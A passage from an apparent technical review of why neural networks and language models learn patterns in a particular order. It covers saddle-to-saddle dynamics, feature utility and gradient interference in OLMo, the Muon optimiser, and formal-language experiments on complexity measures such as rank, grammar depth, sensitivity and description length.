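| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

In this setting, stronger modes are learned first because the network has two layers. With a single layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode starting from zero would reach half its final strength after 0.69τ, whatever its singular value.

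### Why small initial weights produce plateaus

Each layer learns a mode very slowly while the mode's strength in the other layer is close to zero, as with the two parts of the n-gram circuit. The mode grows exponentially during this time, by a factor of e^(2st/τ), but it starts so small that the loss barely changes. Once the mode is large enough to affect the loss, it soon reaches its final strength.

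Smaller initial weights delay each mode's rise without slowing it. If both modes start at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, they reach half strength at 1.90τ and 6.91τ. The strong mode still takes 0.55τ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, and the weak one still takes 2.20τ. The loss curve therefore has a longer plateau between two drops that are as steep as before.

The plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss would fall if the weights moved in the right direction. One saddle point is where all the weights are zero, and another is where the network has fully learned the strong mode but the weak one is still at zero. Training has saddle-to-saddle dynamics when it passes close to a series of these points.

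The assumption that the weights start out aligned with the modes looks especially artificial. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, replaced it with a random start, in which one layer is zero and the other has small random weights of a particular form. They found that the network's directions line up with those of the data while the loss is still flat. It then learns the modes from strongest to weakest, each at a time close to

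log(1/ρ) / (2s),

where ρ sets the size of the initial weights. This has the same form as the earlier result, in which a mode's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. Martin and colleagues still assume uncorrelated inputs with equal variance.

When the number of modes becomes very large, the separate steps merge into a continuous process, but the network still learns stronger modes before weaker ones.

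### From linear networks to attention

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this explanation to networks made of interchangeable units, which can be neurons, the filters of an image network, or attention heads.

They prove that a wider network can get stuck at the points where a narrower network stops learning. Suppose a model with one attention head has reached its best solution, and a second head is added with weights of zero. The second head adds nothing to the output and its gradient is zero, so neither head changes. The two-head model could do better, but only after the second head's weights move away from zero.

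A wide network can also behave like a narrow one between these points. Two units with identical weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero. In practice, small initial differences between units eventually grow. If only one or a few units grow at a time, the network moves from a solution that needs one unit to a solution that needs two, and so on. Zhang and colleagues define the complexity of a solution as the number of units needed to express it. For a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, this corresponds to the number of kinks in the function. For attention, it is the number of heads.

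Units grow one at a time for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks, they do so because modes have different singular values. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention that omits the exponentials, they do so because heads have different initial weights. A head's weights grow roughly according to dv/dt = v², so a small initial lead becomes a large one. If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, when the second has only reached 0.0196. Under exponential growth, the first head would stay twice as large as the second.

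Zhang and colleagues tested this difference in simulations. When they made all the modes equally strong, a linear network learned them together after one initial plateau, while linear attention still had several plateaus, though shorter ones. Adding heads to linear attention also shortened the plateaus, because the best-placed heads then start closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. A plateau in a model with attention is therefore weak evidence that the next pattern is weaker than the last, since chance differences between heads could also cause it.

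The strength of patterns can still determine what linear attention learns first. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates an earlier result for models that learn to do linear regression from examples in their context. If the key and query weights are separate matrices, as in ordinary Transformers, the model learns the directions in the data one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue (the strongest direction) to the smallest. If the weights are merged into one matrix, a single head can express the whole solution, and the loss drops only once.

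### What remains unproved for language models

Zhang and colleagues' results about the points where a network can get stuck apply to deep networks, including ones with standard attention, but their analysis of how training moves between these points covers only two-layer networks. They trained some deeper networks that also learned in stages, and conjecture that similar rules apply to each layer. They leave open which parts of a Transformer would gain units at each stage: its attention layers, its feed-forward layers or the connections that skip over layers.

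Other proofs cover only the beginning of training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses how a deep network with small initial weights leaves the saddle point where all weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weights in layer ℓ exceeds all the others by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at layer 16. The paper suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network then moves from saddle to saddle.

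*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses the first stage of training in a simplified attention model with small initial weights. All the weights except the keys and queries quickly grow along a single direction. The key and query weights stay close to zero, so a head attends almost evenly to all the tokens available to it. This is consistent with the behaviour of the small Transformers that learned to predict from attended tokens before they learned where to attend.

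Plateaus also occur when small Transformers learn to count n-grams in their context. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic Transformers. Real pretraining also uses a different loss and finite steps, and its initial weights may be too large. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, so language models could also learn in roughly this order without plateaus.

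### Frequency multiplied by variance

The linear theory treats the data as a single task. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture of tasks that differ in frequency. They mainly asked why large models learn tasks that small ones don't, but their answer includes a rule for ranking everything there is to learn.

Each task is a linear regression whose target depends on several features, which are directions in the input. Each feature accounts for some of the target's variance. Different tasks use different directions, so learning one task doesn't help with another. The network compresses every input into N numbers using the same weights for all tasks, then predicts the target from those numbers using a separate set of output weights for each task. It receives each example's task label along with the input.

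N is the width of the network, and it limits how many features the network can keep. If the network drops feature j of task k, its squared error on that task rises by the feature's variance, λₖⱼ. Only a share πₖ of the examples belong to the task, so the average loss rises by

uₖⱼ = πₖ λₖⱼ.

This is the feature utility. Huang and colleagues prove that a network of width N minimizes the loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

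Suppose 70% of the examples belong to task A and 30% to task B, and each task has three features, with variances 1, 1/4 and 1/9.

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × variance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.7 × 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | B1 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | A2 | 0.7 × 1/4 | 0.175 |
| 4 | A3 | 0.7 × 1/9 | 0.078 |
| 5 | B2 | 0.3 × 1/4 | 0.075 |
| 6 | B3 | 0.3 × 1/9 | 0.033 |

The best network of width 3 keeps A1, B1 and A2. Its loss is the sum of the other three utilities, or 0.186. The network learns the main feature of the rarer task before the finer details of the common one, so the rule ranks parts of tasks rather than whole tasks.

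The theorem describes the best final solution for each width. Huang and colleagues only expect a network to follow the same order during training, because of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Most of their evidence from the regression tasks is also about final solutions. They trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks and recorded which features each had learned by the end. In the simplest version, where each task had one feature, the tasks appeared in order of frequency as the width increased, almost exactly as predicted. This order comes from comparing finished networks, and a single network might acquire the same features in a different order during training.

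Huang and colleagues also varied the complexity of the tasks, which they define by how many features the target depends on. In their main experiments, five features accounted for 90% of each task's variance. When they let this number range from 2 to 12, frequency alone no longer predicted what the networks would keep. Part of a rare, complex task could have higher utility than the minor features of a more common task. Utility still predicted the losses well.

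### Why small networks lose rare tasks

Training a small network for longer may not help it learn a rare task. Huang and colleagues trained networks of six widths for a million steps, ten times as long as usual, and the networks still didn't improve on the tasks they hadn't learned by the usual end of training. The researchers attribute this to gradient interference, in which updates from common tasks undo what the network has learned from a rare one.

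The interference depends on how much of the common tasks the network has yet to learn. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient from the common tasks is at most

2√(λ₁δ),

where λ₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, and δ is the total utility that the network has not yet captured. A wide network can capture nearly all of it. If δ falls by a factor of 100, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 10, and the common tasks have much less power to overwrite anything else. A narrow network always has some of δ left, so their gradient can stay strong.

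A network learns a rare feature only if that feature's utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature it would otherwise keep. Suppose 99% of the examples belong to a common task whose features have variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and 1% belong to a rare task with a single feature of variance 1. The rare feature has a utility of 0.01, compared with 0.0122 for the ninth common feature and 0.0099 for the tenth. A network of width 9 therefore learns only common features, while a network of width 10 learns the rare feature in place of the tenth common one.

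Even a narrow network learns a little from each rare example, but it forgets this before the next one. In a model with one neuron and two tasks, Huang and colleagues show that each update on the common task multiplies the neuron's slight alignment with the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, 82% of the alignment remains after 10 common updates and 13% after 100. (The forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured for invented facts in OLMo slowed down over time, so this exponential decay is probably too simple for language models.)

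Huang and colleagues separated the effect of these gaps from the effect of frequency by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then putting many examples of it into one batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task after each such batch but lost it before the next, while wider networks retained enough to build on. With longer gaps, networks of every width retained less of the task at the end of training, but the drop was much larger in narrow networks.

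### New tasks injected into OLMo's training data

Huang and colleagues then tested this account on language models. They trained OLMo models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added artificial tasks to the data. They varied how often the tasks appeared but not their complexity, which they consider hard to define for natural tasks.

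They chose 100 random tokens and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label showing whether the first has the lower number. In "resort zebrafish pony", the label "pony" means that "resort" has the lower number. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The numbers never appear in the text, so a model has to work out the order of the tokens from the examples. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them reserved for testing.

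The tasks ranged in frequency from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a run of 50,000 steps contained about 5,000 examples, so a model trained on each one only about once. The larger models learned the rare tasks much better than the smaller models did, including on token pairs they had not trained on.

Huang and colleagues found that at 10 to 100 examples per batch, model size mostly affected how efficiently the models used the data. Models with the same loss on ordinary text also had roughly the same loss on the comparison task, regardless of size. At one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another at higher task losses, while the larger ones continued to improve. Models that perform almost identically on a more common task can therefore perform differently on a rare one.

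Within each run, the models learned tasks in order of frequency. These tasks included the injected comparison task and two natural ones: continuing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number, and adding two numbers below 100. This result is direct evidence about order during training, which the theorem doesn't provide. But the natural tasks differ from the injected one in more than frequency, and Huang and colleagues could only estimate a lower limit for how often the natural tasks occur. Runs that differed only in the frequency of the injected task provide stronger evidence that frequency has an effect. The effect of variance, the other half of feature utility, remains untested in language models.

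Huang and colleagues also found signs of interference inside the models. They estimated the direction in which the weights would have to move to improve on the comparison task. For the neurons most involved in the task, they then measured the cosine similarity (0 for unrelated directions) between this direction and the actual gradients.

| Model and source of the gradient | Similarity to the task direction |
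|---|---|
| 1B, whole batch containing the task | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| 300M, whole batch containing the task | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| 1B, ordinary text only | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |
| 20M, ordinary text only | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text had almost no effect along the task direction, so the model could retain what it had learned from the injected examples. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text pushed the weights along this direction by amounts that varied from batch to batch. The average push would have helped slightly with the task, so the interference in this model looks more like noise that obscures a weak signal than steady pressure in the opposite direction.

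This account may explain why the two smallest OLMo 2 models never learned to compare countries by area. Testing it would require similar gradient measurements on those models. Huang and colleagues did not study larger models or ones trained for much longer, and they present interference as one cause among several. A small model may also be unable to represent a task, or may need more examples of it.

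### Strength is partly frequency

A pattern's strength depends partly on its frequency, so a theory that ranks patterns by strength does not show that models learn simple patterns first. In the example with tasks A and B, feature A3 ranks just ahead of B2. If A's share of the examples falls from 70% to 69%, A3's utility becomes 0.0767 and B2's becomes 0.0775, so B2 moves ahead even though neither feature has become simpler or more complex.

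In the linear theory, the covariance between input and output is also proportional to how often a skill is needed. Suppose a skill applies to a share f of the examples. In those examples, the relevant input is either 1 or −1 and the correct output equals it. In all other examples, the input is zero. The covariance is then f. In the version of the linear network that Nam and colleagues use for such skills, a connection that starts at 0.001 reaches half strength at time 3.45τ/f, which is 34.5τ for a skill needed in 10% of the examples and 345τ for one needed in 1%. Learning time is therefore inversely proportional to frequency, as Michaud and colleagues assumed in one version of their model.

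Nam and colleagues report that this model closely predicted how a small nonlinear network learned parity tasks, once they had fitted it to the first task. The tasks were equally complex and differed only in frequency, so the result supports the theory but provides no evidence that complexity has an effect.

Zhang and colleagues measure a solution's complexity by the number of units it needs. This number depends on the architecture but not on frequency. Many different solutions may need only one unit, however. In a linear network, the strength of the modes determines which of these the network learns first, and that strength depends partly on frequency.

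Covariance also does not capture some patterns at all. If inputs are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the product of three of them, x₁x₂x₃, has zero covariance with each input. The linear theory would assign it a strength of zero, but a nonlinear network can learn it. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* studies data in which every input is equally strong, and proposes that learning time depends on a property of the target function called its leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because the network can add one input at a time.

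The paper conjectures that, with d inputs, learning takes a number of steps roughly proportional to d^max(leap, 2). With 100 inputs, that is a million steps for the product alone and 10,000 for the sum. The paper proves a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. The leap measures a priori complexity, so if the conjecture is right, complexity alone can delay learning, at least on artificial data.

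Feature utility would be hard to calculate for a real language skill. Researchers can estimate how often text calls for a plural noun, but they don't know what features a model will use to form plurals or how much variance each will explain. A cleaner test would use artificial tasks with known features. A feature with variance 4 in a task that makes up 10% of the data has the same utility as a feature with variance 1 in a task that makes up 40%. If utility determines the order in which features are learned, a network should learn both at about the same time.

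### A different optimiser can change the order

The theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which weaker patterns produce smaller updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, an optimiser that removes much of this difference. Muon splits each update to a weight matrix into its singular directions and gives them all approximately equal size, so a direction that would have received a tiny update moves about as fast as the strongest one.

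In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns every mode at the same speed. If both layers' strengths grow by 1 per unit of time from nearly zero, a mode has strength t² at time t, and a mode with final strength s is complete at time √s. A mode with s = 1 is complete at time 1 and a mode with s = 4 at time 2, so the weaker mode finishes first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. If a mode instead counts as learned when its strength reaches 0.5, the network learns both at the same time, 0.71. The simplified optimiser is faster than gradient descent because it avoids the saddles. Dragutinović and colleagues derive a similar result for linear attention, where gradient descent learns one head at a time and the simplified Muon learns them all together.

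They also trained an image classifier with the full version of Muon. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. The network began to use the pixel early in training with Muon, but relied on the digit alone for much longer with gradient descent. By the end of training, the network trained with Muon relied mainly on the pixel, while the one trained with gradient descent still relied mainly on the digit.

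Learning one component at a time can help a network find structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats that all expressed the same simple rule. It was trained on 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent found a solution that also worked for the other 35, but the simplified Muon fitted the 14 without finding the shared rule. But when Dragutinović and colleagues made the misleading pixel bright enough, gradient descent learned the pixel first and so did worse than Muon.

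These experiments used small networks, so they don't show how Muon affects the order in which a language model learns skills. Adam, long the default optimiser for large networks, also rescales updates, so if a language model learns the strongest patterns first, the cause may not be the one the linear theory describes. The question matters more in practice now that large models are trained with Muon, among them DeepSeek-V4, according to Dragutinović and colleagues. Researchers could test Muon's effect by training two copies of a language model on the same text, one with Muon and one with Adam, and comparing when they acquire each skill.

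## Formal languages as a test of complexity fixed in advance

In an invented language, researchers can set how complicated a rule is and how often it applies. They can therefore test whether a complexity measure fixed in advance still predicts acquisition times when the rules are equally common, or make a complicated rule more common than a simple one. Few experiments follow this design exactly, and most measure how well a network does after a fixed amount of training or how much data it needs to learn.

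### Regular and context-free languages

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a regular language, since a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize them by tracking only the last symbol. The strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on form a context-free language. Recognizing them takes a stack or a counter because the number of a's to count has no upper limit.

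Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, point out that these two languages may have roughly the same description length, although they need different machines. Description length therefore predicts that a network will learn them about equally fast from equal amounts of data, while machine type predicts that it will learn the regular one first.

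Researchers studying language models usually add probabilities to the rules, so that a model has a distribution to match. The Markov chains in the induction head experiments are a simple case.

### Random languages with a fixed number of states

In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) generated 2,100 random machines with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They sampled 20,000 strings from each machine and trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 Transformers on these strings. All these languages are regular, so the type of machine can't explain why some were harder than others.

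The researchers measured difficulty by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the machine's distribution p and the trained model's distribution q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)],

where the sum runs over all strings y. This is the model's loss minus the entropy of the language, so a language doesn't count as hard merely because it is unpredictable.

Borenstein and colleagues were particularly interested in a property called rank. In each state, the machine has a list of scores for the possible next symbols, which it converts to probabilities as a language model does. The rank is the number of independent lists. For example, three states with the scores (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2) have a rank of 2, because the third list is the sum of the first two. They proved that a neural model can match a language exactly only if its internal vector has at least as many numbers as the language's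 rank. They also created up to eight versions of each machine, with different ranks but the same states, symbols and transitions.

The table gives the results of a regression on all the properties at once. Each number is the change in divergence, in bits, when a property increases by one standard deviation.

| Property | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Average string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
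| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Number of symbols | +0.22 (not significant) | +2.10 |
| Entropy of the language | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the model's internal vector | −0.63 | −2.76 |

The number of states, the textbook measure of a machine's size, had little effect once the regression included the other properties, and rank mattered much more. The effect of string length comes partly from the scoring, because the divergence adds up errors over the whole string. A model that loses 0.1 bits per symbol has a divergence of 1 bit on strings that average 10 symbols and 5 bits on strings that average 50.

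The models did better on languages with higher entropy. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that this is because a truly random language is trivial to imitate. But longer strings usually have higher entropy, so the regression may not have fully separated the effects of length and entropy. The results are also not direct evidence about acquisition time, because the researchers compared trained models and did not vary the amount of data. A high-rank language might take longer to learn, or the models might never learn it fully.

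### Deeper rules and weaker correlations

Context-free grammars can have several levels of rules, so researchers can use them to test whether networks learn the levels in order. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) uses grammars in which a hidden symbol produces a pair of symbols, and each of those produces another pair. Three levels of rules give a string of eight tokens, and the model has to predict the last one. The token before it comes from the same lowest-level rule, while the tokens in the first half of the string are related to it only through the top-level rule.

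Suppose that each level has v symbols and that each hidden symbol can produce m different pairs, all equally likely. The correlation between two tokens shrinks by a factor of m for every additional level that separates them. To detect a correlation that is m times weaker against random noise, a learner needs m² times as many examples. Cagnetta and Wyart estimate that a network needs about

P(ℓ) = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v)

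examples to use the rules at level ℓ, counting from the bottom. With v = 32 and m = 8, that is about 340 examples for the first level, 22,000 for the second and 1.4 million for the third.

The loss of three-layer Transformers fell in steps at roughly these training set sizes. Cagnetta and Wyart also found that internal layers of image-style convolutional networks began to represent the hidden symbols at the predicted sizes. When they changed the tokens that a hidden symbol had produced but not the symbol itself, the relevant layers barely responded. These results compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data, so they are evidence about how much data each level requires. Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that gradient descent must follow the same sequence within one run.

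These grammars also don't separate depth from the strength of the statistical signal, because correlations weaken with each deeper level. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, fixed the depth at two levels and varied how evenly the grammar spread probability over the possible rules. Each symbol can produce many different pairs in a dense grammar, but nearly always produces one of a handful in a sparse one. They trained a small Transformer to predict the fourth token of a string from the first three.

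| Grammar | How time grows with vocabulary size V | Effect of doubling V |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, using the neighbouring token | V | 2 times as long |
| Dense, using all three tokens | V³ | 8 times as long |
| Sparse, using all three tokens | √V | 1.4 times as long |

With 48 symbols, the model learned the dense grammar in two stages, and the second took about a thousand times as long as the first. It learned the sparse grammar in a single step, even though distant tokens contributed more information relative to the neighbouring token in that grammar than in the dense one. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns a grammar level by level.

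Frequency could still explain the difference, because the same pairs recur much more often in a sparse grammar. In a simpler setting, with only one level of rules, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta calculated how frequency affects the learning of a table of scores for pairs of tokens. With V equally common tokens, the scores for what follows a given token get a useful gradient in only 1/V of the examples. This makes the average gradient V times smaller but the noise only √V times smaller. The Adam optimiser divides by the noise, so in a sparse grammar the learning time grows roughly as √V, whereas under plain gradient descent it would grow as V. Under Adam, a pattern that is a hundred times rarer may therefore take only about ten times as long to learn, rather than the hundred times that Michaud and colleagues assumed in one version of their model.

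### Learning which words go together

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT model on a language with two kinds of rules. A grammar determined the order of nouns, verbs and other word types. Separate constraints determined which words could occur together, so "tall" and "walk" could apply to a man but not to a telephone.

The model began to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, and after about 10,000 steps it learned which descriptions fitted which nouns. Performance on narrower tasks, such as putting scrambled sentences in order, improved shortly after the model learned the relevant rules. This order is compatible with a preference for simple rules, but frequency could also explain it, because the grammar applies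 to every sentence while a particular noun and description rarely occur together.

Lubana and colleagues explained the last stage using percolation, a theory of how networks become connected. Here, a noun and a property are linked whenever they occur in the same sentence. If "man" occurs with "walks" and "tall", and "lawyer" occurs with "walks", a model could infer that a lawyer can also be tall. With few links, the words form many small, separate groups. Once the number of links passes a threshold, most words join one large group, and many more inferences become possible.

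For N nouns and K properties, the threshold is about √(NK) links. In the main experiment, each class of related words had 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of the 162,000 possible links would be enough. The theory predicts how the timing should change with K, but not the exact training step. When Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties, the model learned the grammar and the verb constraints at the same time as before, but it learned the descriptions later, by a factor that grew as √K, as predicted.

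Adding properties also makes each pair rarer, so frequency could produce the same delay. If the time to learn a pair were inversely proportional to its frequency, four times as many properties would take four times as long, but the observed time only doubled. The square-root rule that Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived for Adam predicts this doubling, even for a model that only memorised pairs. However, Lubana and colleagues' model scored 30 to 35%, and memorising the pairs in its training data would have given it at most about 20%, so it must have inferred some pairs it had not seen.

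The theory doesn't explain why the delay on the unscrambling task grew as K^1.5, so that four times as many properties made the model take eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no other explanation. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of nouns.

### Sensitivity and the parity problem

For functions of bits, a natural measure of complexity is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd, has the highest possible average sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes the output. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, because only that bit affects the output.

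| Function of four bits | Sensitivity at 0000 | At 0011 | At 0111 | Average over all 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More ones than zeros | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why Transformers struggle with parity on long inputs. An attention head that spreads its attention over 1,000 bits gives each of them about a thousandth of the weight, so flipping one bit barely changes the head's output, even though it reverses the correct answer. Layer normalisation, which rescales the Transformer's internal vectors, can amplify small differences, but it then also amplifies small errors in the model's weights.

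Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable. Suppose a Transformer computes a function with outputs of 1 and −1, and each weight then changes by a tiny random amount. For very long inputs and a sufficiently wide network, the average squared change in the output is at least about

average sensitivity / n,

where n is the number of input bits. For parity this is 1, which is as large as the error of a network that outputs 0 for every input. For the first-bit function it is 1/n, which approaches zero. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow valley of the loss, which is hard for gradient descent to find. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later research that also linked low sensitivity to wider valleys for functions that aren't Boolean.

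This theorem applies to long inputs and doesn't predict a learning time. Transformers learn parity well when only a few input bits matter. The three-bit parity tasks that Michaud and colleagues used have an average sensitivity of 3, however long the input is.

Writing out intermediate steps also makes parity much easier. A model that reads 0110 can write the running parity after each bit, which is 0, 1, 0, 0. Each new value depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), such steps make the valley much wider.

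### Where the measures disagree

Parity is simple by most other standards. Its description is short, and a machine with two states can compute it by switching state whenever it reads a one. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a more powerful machine, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

| Task | Machine needed | Average sensitivity for n bits | Transformers on long strings |
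|---|---|---|---|
| Report the first bit | fixed number of states | 1 | learn it well |
| Compute parity | fixed number of states | n | struggle |
| Find the majority | stack or counter | grows as √n | learn it and generalise to longer strings |

Sensitivity correctly predicts that Transformers learn majority before parity, while the type of machine each task requires predicts the opposite order. But recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalise to longer strings, probably because they can carry the running answer from one bit to the next, as the two-state machine does. Even a measure fixed before training may therefore predict the order for one architecture and fail for another. The evidence is mostly about whether a network learns these tasks at all, or whether its solution works on longer strings, and it doesn't include acquisition times for tasks that compete within one training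 run.

### Shortest descriptions in different notations

Description length depends on the operations that the notation provides, even though it might seem less dependent on the learner. The table shows how many operators it takes to write three rules about the bits x and y. The operator NAND means "not both".

| Rule | Using only NAND | Using only OR and NOT |
|---|---|---|
| Not both x and y | 1 | 3 |
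| x or y, or both | 3 | 1 |
| Exactly one of x and y | 5 | 7 |

The first rule is simpler than the second in one notation and more complicated in the other. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) describe the same problem for all 65,536 functions of four bits. In a notation with nine operators, none of these functions needs more than eight symbols. With only NAND, some need 16, and with only OR and NOT, some need 35.

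Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string, only partly avoids this problem. Changing the programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can exceed the difference in complexity between two short patterns. Researchers also still have to choose how to write a pattern as a string. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that different ways of encoding the meanings of words such as "most" lead to different complexity rankings.

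They argue that ease of learning is a better measure. In one of their experiments, networks learned the quantifier "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". The ranking of quantifiers by ease of learning was similar for LSTMs and Transformers, and it predicted a property common to quantifiers in human languages better than logical complexity did. They propose that natural meanings have the same order of difficulty for all sufficiently general learners, though they accept that this can't be true of all possible tasks.

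This argument is useful for linguistics, but using ease of learning to explain the order of learning in pretraining would be circular. One could avoid the circularity by measuring difficulty in one kind of network and using it to predict acquisition times in another. The example of parity suggests that this may fail, and the supporting evidence comes from networks trained to classify examples rather than to predict text.

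What a network learns easily can also depend on its previous training. Goodale and colleagues searched for initial weights from which LSTMs could quickly learn formal languages. Training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000 varied ones. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used a type of network that can't easily count. They concluded that the LSTMs had acquired reusable mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for short descriptions.

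### Word order and the order of the data

*What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) tests whether the order of the training data changes which languages are easy to model. It uses 96 invented languages that differ only in word order, such as whether the verb comes before its object and whether adjectives come before nouns. Reversing one of these choices doesn't make a grammar longer, so description length gives no reason to expect the languages to differ in difficulty.

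For each language, the researchers trained recurrent networks, LSTMs and Transformers on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words. One group of models received the sentences in random order. The other started with three-word sentences and moved on to longer ones in six stages, with a few shorter sentences mixed in. The researchers then measured perplexity on new sentences. The table gives the LSTMs' results for two of the basic word orders.

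| Word order | 3–8 words, random order | 3–8 words, short to long | 11–20 words, random order | 11–20 words, short to long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, object, verb | 38.7 | 44.4 | 131.9 | 113.8 |
| Verb, object, subject | 38.5 | 44.4 | 207.5 | 163.7 |

The two word orders were about equally easy on sentences of familiar length. On longer sentences, the first order, which is much more common among the world's languages, was far easier. But perplexity also depends on how unpredictable the language itself is, so some of the gap could come from differences between the test sentences.

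Training from short to long sentences changed the models' preferences. On the short sentences, the LSTMs' perplexities with and without this training had a correlation of only 0.036 across the 96 languages. These perplexities differed so little between the main word orders that small changes could alter their ranking, although El-Naggar and colleagues found that the change was generally larger than the variation between seeds. On the long sentences, where the differences were large, common word orders were easier with both kinds of training. In most comparisons, though, the models' preferences matched real languages less well after short-to-long training.

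The effect may also be specific to this schedule. In the final stage, 75% of the sentences had eight words, which may be why the models became worse at short sentences. El-Naggar and colleagues tested only one schedule and drew no strong conclusion about whether training from simple to complex helps. They measured perplexity after training, so their results don't show when the models learned each word order.

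### From invented languages to web text

Some results from invented languages can't transfer directly to natural language. The dense grammar's second stage grew as V³. If web text behaved the same way, going from 48 symbols to Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 would make that stage take about a billion times as long. Real models learn to use more than the previous token early in training, so natural language can't be much like a dense random grammar. Words in natural language differ enormously in frequency, and many combinations of them are highly predictable.

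Some evidence from real text supports the link between weak correlations and the need for more data. Cagnetta and Wyart trained small Transformers on characters from Shakespeare's plays and from Wikipedia. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between two characters fell roughly as the distance between them to the power −1.4. From this they predicted that the amount of data needed to benefit from a context of length t would grow as t^2.8, so doubling the context would require about seven times as much data. The loss curves for different context lengths fitted this prediction. This result concerns distance and the strength of correlations, and it doesn't show that the models learned grammatical levels one by one.

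Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) write in *What's in a Tree?* that the relevance of hierarchical models to realistic text is underexplored. They built "tree-grams", which combine neighbouring tokens in a tree and learn the hidden features from real text. On a collection of simple children's stories, tree-grams predicted the next token about as well as large neural models with contexts of up to about eight tokens, but did worse with longer ones. A tree-structured model can therefore imitate short stretches of text, though this doesn't prove that the text has the same structure.

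Tree-grams can also generate text with a chosen maximum context length. Das and colleagues used this text to study learning rates and fine-tuning, but researchers could also use it to study the order of learning. They could add patterns with different context lengths to the text, make each pattern equally common, and record when a model acquires each one. They could then repeat the experiment, making the longest patterns the most common.

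## Prerequisites: skills that need other skills first

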